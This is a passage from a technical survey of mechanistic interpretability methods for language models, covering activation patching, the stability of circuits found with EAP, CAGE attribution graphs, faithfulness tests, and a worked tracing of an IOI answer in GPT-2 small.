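Copying part of a vector can have more effect than copying the whole vector, as a two-number example shows. Suppose the output is the sum of the two numbers, and changing the sentence raises only the first, from 0 to 1. Copying the whole vector raises the output by 1. Copying only the part along the direction (0.92, 0.38) adds (0.85, 0.35), which raises the output by about 1.2. The excess comes from raising the second number, which the new sentence leaves unchanged. Inside a transformer, such a change can make a later head attend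 more strongly to the patched position.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the verb of a film review at layer 10. They measured each effect as a share of the change in output from switching the whole sentence. Copying the whole vector had an effect of 0.09, while copying just the learned part had one of 0.86. Freezing attention removed nearly all of this excess. At the last word, freezing attention removed none of it, because the learned direction there affects the output even if no later head attends to it.

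The training objective explains much of the excess. Changing only the objective, to target the effect of switching the sentence instead of rewarding ever larger effects, brought DAS to within a median of 3% of that effect at the final vector before the output. This matters for benchmarks such as MIB (2025), which rank methods for locating a concept by how strongly or how often a patch produces the intended answer. A method can rank higher because its objective rewards large effects, even if it describes the network no better. MIB also reports the effect of copying the whole vector, which is a useful comparison for a method's score.

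Neither 0.90 nor 0.39 applies directly to attribution graphs. Like a DAS direction, a transcoder feature is only part of a vector, but it is trained for accurate reconstruction rather than for a large effect on the answer.

### Whether a circuit holds beyond one set of prompts

An attribution graph explains one prompt, but researchers often want the circuit for a whole task, so they usually average each connection's score over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable these circuits are. They resampled the prompts 100 times, paraphrased them and varied the settings of EAP and EAP-IG, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either one. Two circuits of 100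 connections with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

The circuits changed substantially under nearly every kind of variation. Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of every connection on each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, and these effects varied widely between prompts. Even a perfect attribution method would therefore give unstable averages on a small set of prompts. EAP and EAP-IG add further errors, and because a connection must pass a cutoff to enter the circuit, a tiny difference in score can exclude it.

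Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced one source of this instability. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, even if most of the change happens in one part of the path. Their method, CEAP, uses conductance, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 while the gradient is 1, then by 0.1 while the gradient is 5. CEAP gives the correct effect of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, while EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 3 and gives 3. CEAP's circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

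Better scores did not make the circuits agree across wordings. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped considerably within each group but almost not at all between them. The overlap within groups makes it unlikely that noise explains the difference. Wu and colleagues also found that the circuits for IOI and Greater-Than depended on the template, and they doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers every phrasing of a task. Averaging over mixed templates can hide this, because the averaged circuit may not describe how the model handles any of them.

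A poor faithfulness score on a single prompt is weaker evidence against a circuit when the full model's output changes very little. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's change in output by the full model's change and measure the distance from 1, so lower scores are better. If the full model's output changes by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.45, the score is 0.1. If the full model's output changes by 0.05 and the circuit's doesn't change, the score is 1, although the absolute error is 0.05 in both cases. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores often came from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed.

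Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, report more stability, but they counted attention heads and whole MLPs instead of connections, and two circuits can connect the same components differently. Across five models and six tasks, they defined each prompt's circuit as its top 10% of components, and the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components in a prompt's circuit.

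These circuits were consistent but not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many MLPs, and in the two Gemma 2 models, MLPs made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits. A component can therefore be necessary for a task because every task depends on it.

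When Li and Subramani scored single neurons instead, removing a task's own circuit did much more damage than removing another task's circuit, but with EAP-IG the task's circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of a prompt's neurons. The method also mattered more than the task. At the component level, EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. A claim about a circuit therefore needs to specify the task, the method and the type of component.

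### Attribution for generated text

When a language model writes several sentences before its answer, the prompt also affects the answer through those sentences. Many methods miss this indirect influence because they score the prompt separately for each generated token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced CAGE, which includes this influence. Its graph connects tokens or sentences, not features inside the model.

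CAGE scores the influence of all earlier text on each generated token, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of direct influences, the total influence along all paths is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Suppose a model writes an intermediate sentence that depends 80% on prompt sentence 1 and 20% on prompt sentence 2. The final answer depends 10% on sentence 1, 30% on sentence 2 and 60% on the intermediate sentence. If we count only direct influence, sentence 2 is three times as important as sentence 1. CAGE also counts influence through the intermediate sentence, so sentence 1 scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and ranks above sentence 2, which scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

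Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and counted how many of the original sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved the result in 17 of 20 comparisons, but this measure favours methods that spread credit evenly, and following more paths tends to spread credit more evenly. The deletion tests, which removed prompt sentences in order of their scores, are better evidence. CAGE predicted the loss of the original output better in every comparison they report, with an average improvement of 16% on maths and 11% on two datasets that involve finding information.

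CAGE has no equivalent of an error node. Because each set of scores adds up to 1, the graph looks complete even if the underlying method has missed something. CAGE also drops negative scores, which hides evidence against an answer, as it does in Layer-CAM. In longer texts, these errors can build up over more steps.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a problem with a common test of attribution scores. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores appeared better at identifying sufficient evidence, at 0.132 against 0.089 for integrated gradients.

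To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, taking the square root of scores of 0.25 and 0.81 gives 0.5 and 0.9 and raises the average from 0.53 to 0.70. With this correction, random scores had the lowest average for sufficient evidence on both models tested. But no attribution method was clearly best, and most beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods had misranked the most important words.

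Grad-ELLM combines the gradient at each attention layer with a measure of how well each earlier token matches the current one. In the paper that introduced it, Grad-ELLM had the best average result when the highest-scoring words were removed, but not when only those words were kept. It adds up the scores at each position across layers, so it can credit a word with content that token mixing brought in from other positions.

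### Tracing one IOI answer

Suppose an analyst wants to know why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The analyst first needs a counterfactual prompt, and the usual one replaces the second "John" with "Mary". If this changes the logit difference from 3.5 to −3.5, the total effect to explain is 7. Since only one word differs, the analyst can credit that word with the whole change without using any attribution method. But comparing these two prompts doesn't show why the model predicts a name at all.

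Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a result that can be used to check the patching code. Copying the residual stream at every position of one layer from one run into the other must produce the full effect of 7, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in the run copied from. Any difference beyond rounding error means the code has a bug.

Attribution patching can then screen all 144 heads, but this gives only a list of candidates. Keeping only the top 20 estimates would miss head 11 in layer 4, which is important, so the analyst should also keep heads with a high reliability score. MLP0 and the residual stream need real patches from the start, because the estimates for them are poor.

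GPT-2 small has few enough heads to patch them all. In a larger model, the analyst could patch the candidates, the doubtful components and a random sample of the rest. If none of 60 randomly chosen low-ranked heads has a large effect, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the low-ranked heads do. Guided-AP can help if the analyst also needs the sizes of many small effects. A real patch measures how much swapping one head's output between these prompts changes the model's output. It doesn't show what the head does or which later components it acts through.

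To establish a route, the analyst can change an early head's output only in the input to one later head and keep all other routes at their original values. If the early head has a total effect of 0.8 and this route alone has an effect of 0.6, the analyst can claim that the route is enough to produce three quarters of the effect on this pair. For a longer chain, patching the whole chain at once is better than multiplying such shares, because the losses may not be independent. Multiplying three links of 75% each, for example, would suggest 42%, but the chain's measured effect could differ.

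Later components may also compensate for a removal. In both the backup and erasure networks described earlier, removing the head alone lowers the logit by 0.5. The analyst can tell the networks apart by removing the head and the later component together, which lowers the logit by 2 if the component was a backup and by only 0.5 if it was erasing the head's output. The analyst can claim that the head's full contribution reached the answer in the normal run only for the backup network.

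Next, the analyst can test the whole circuit by giving every connection outside it the value from the other prompt. If 6.3 of the 7 remains, the circuit is enough to reproduce 90% of the effect on this pair of prompts, though a different circuit might do equally well.

Finally, the analyst should repeat the measurements with new names, both orders of the names and several sentence templates, and report the results for each template. The components should be measured on different prompts from those used to choose them, because components chosen for their high scores will tend to score lower on new prompts. If a route appears in only one template, the claim should be limited to that template. Another useful test is to remove the circuit while the model does an unrelated task, such as Greater-Than. If performance falls just as much there, the model needs these components generally, and they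 are not a mechanism specific to IOI.
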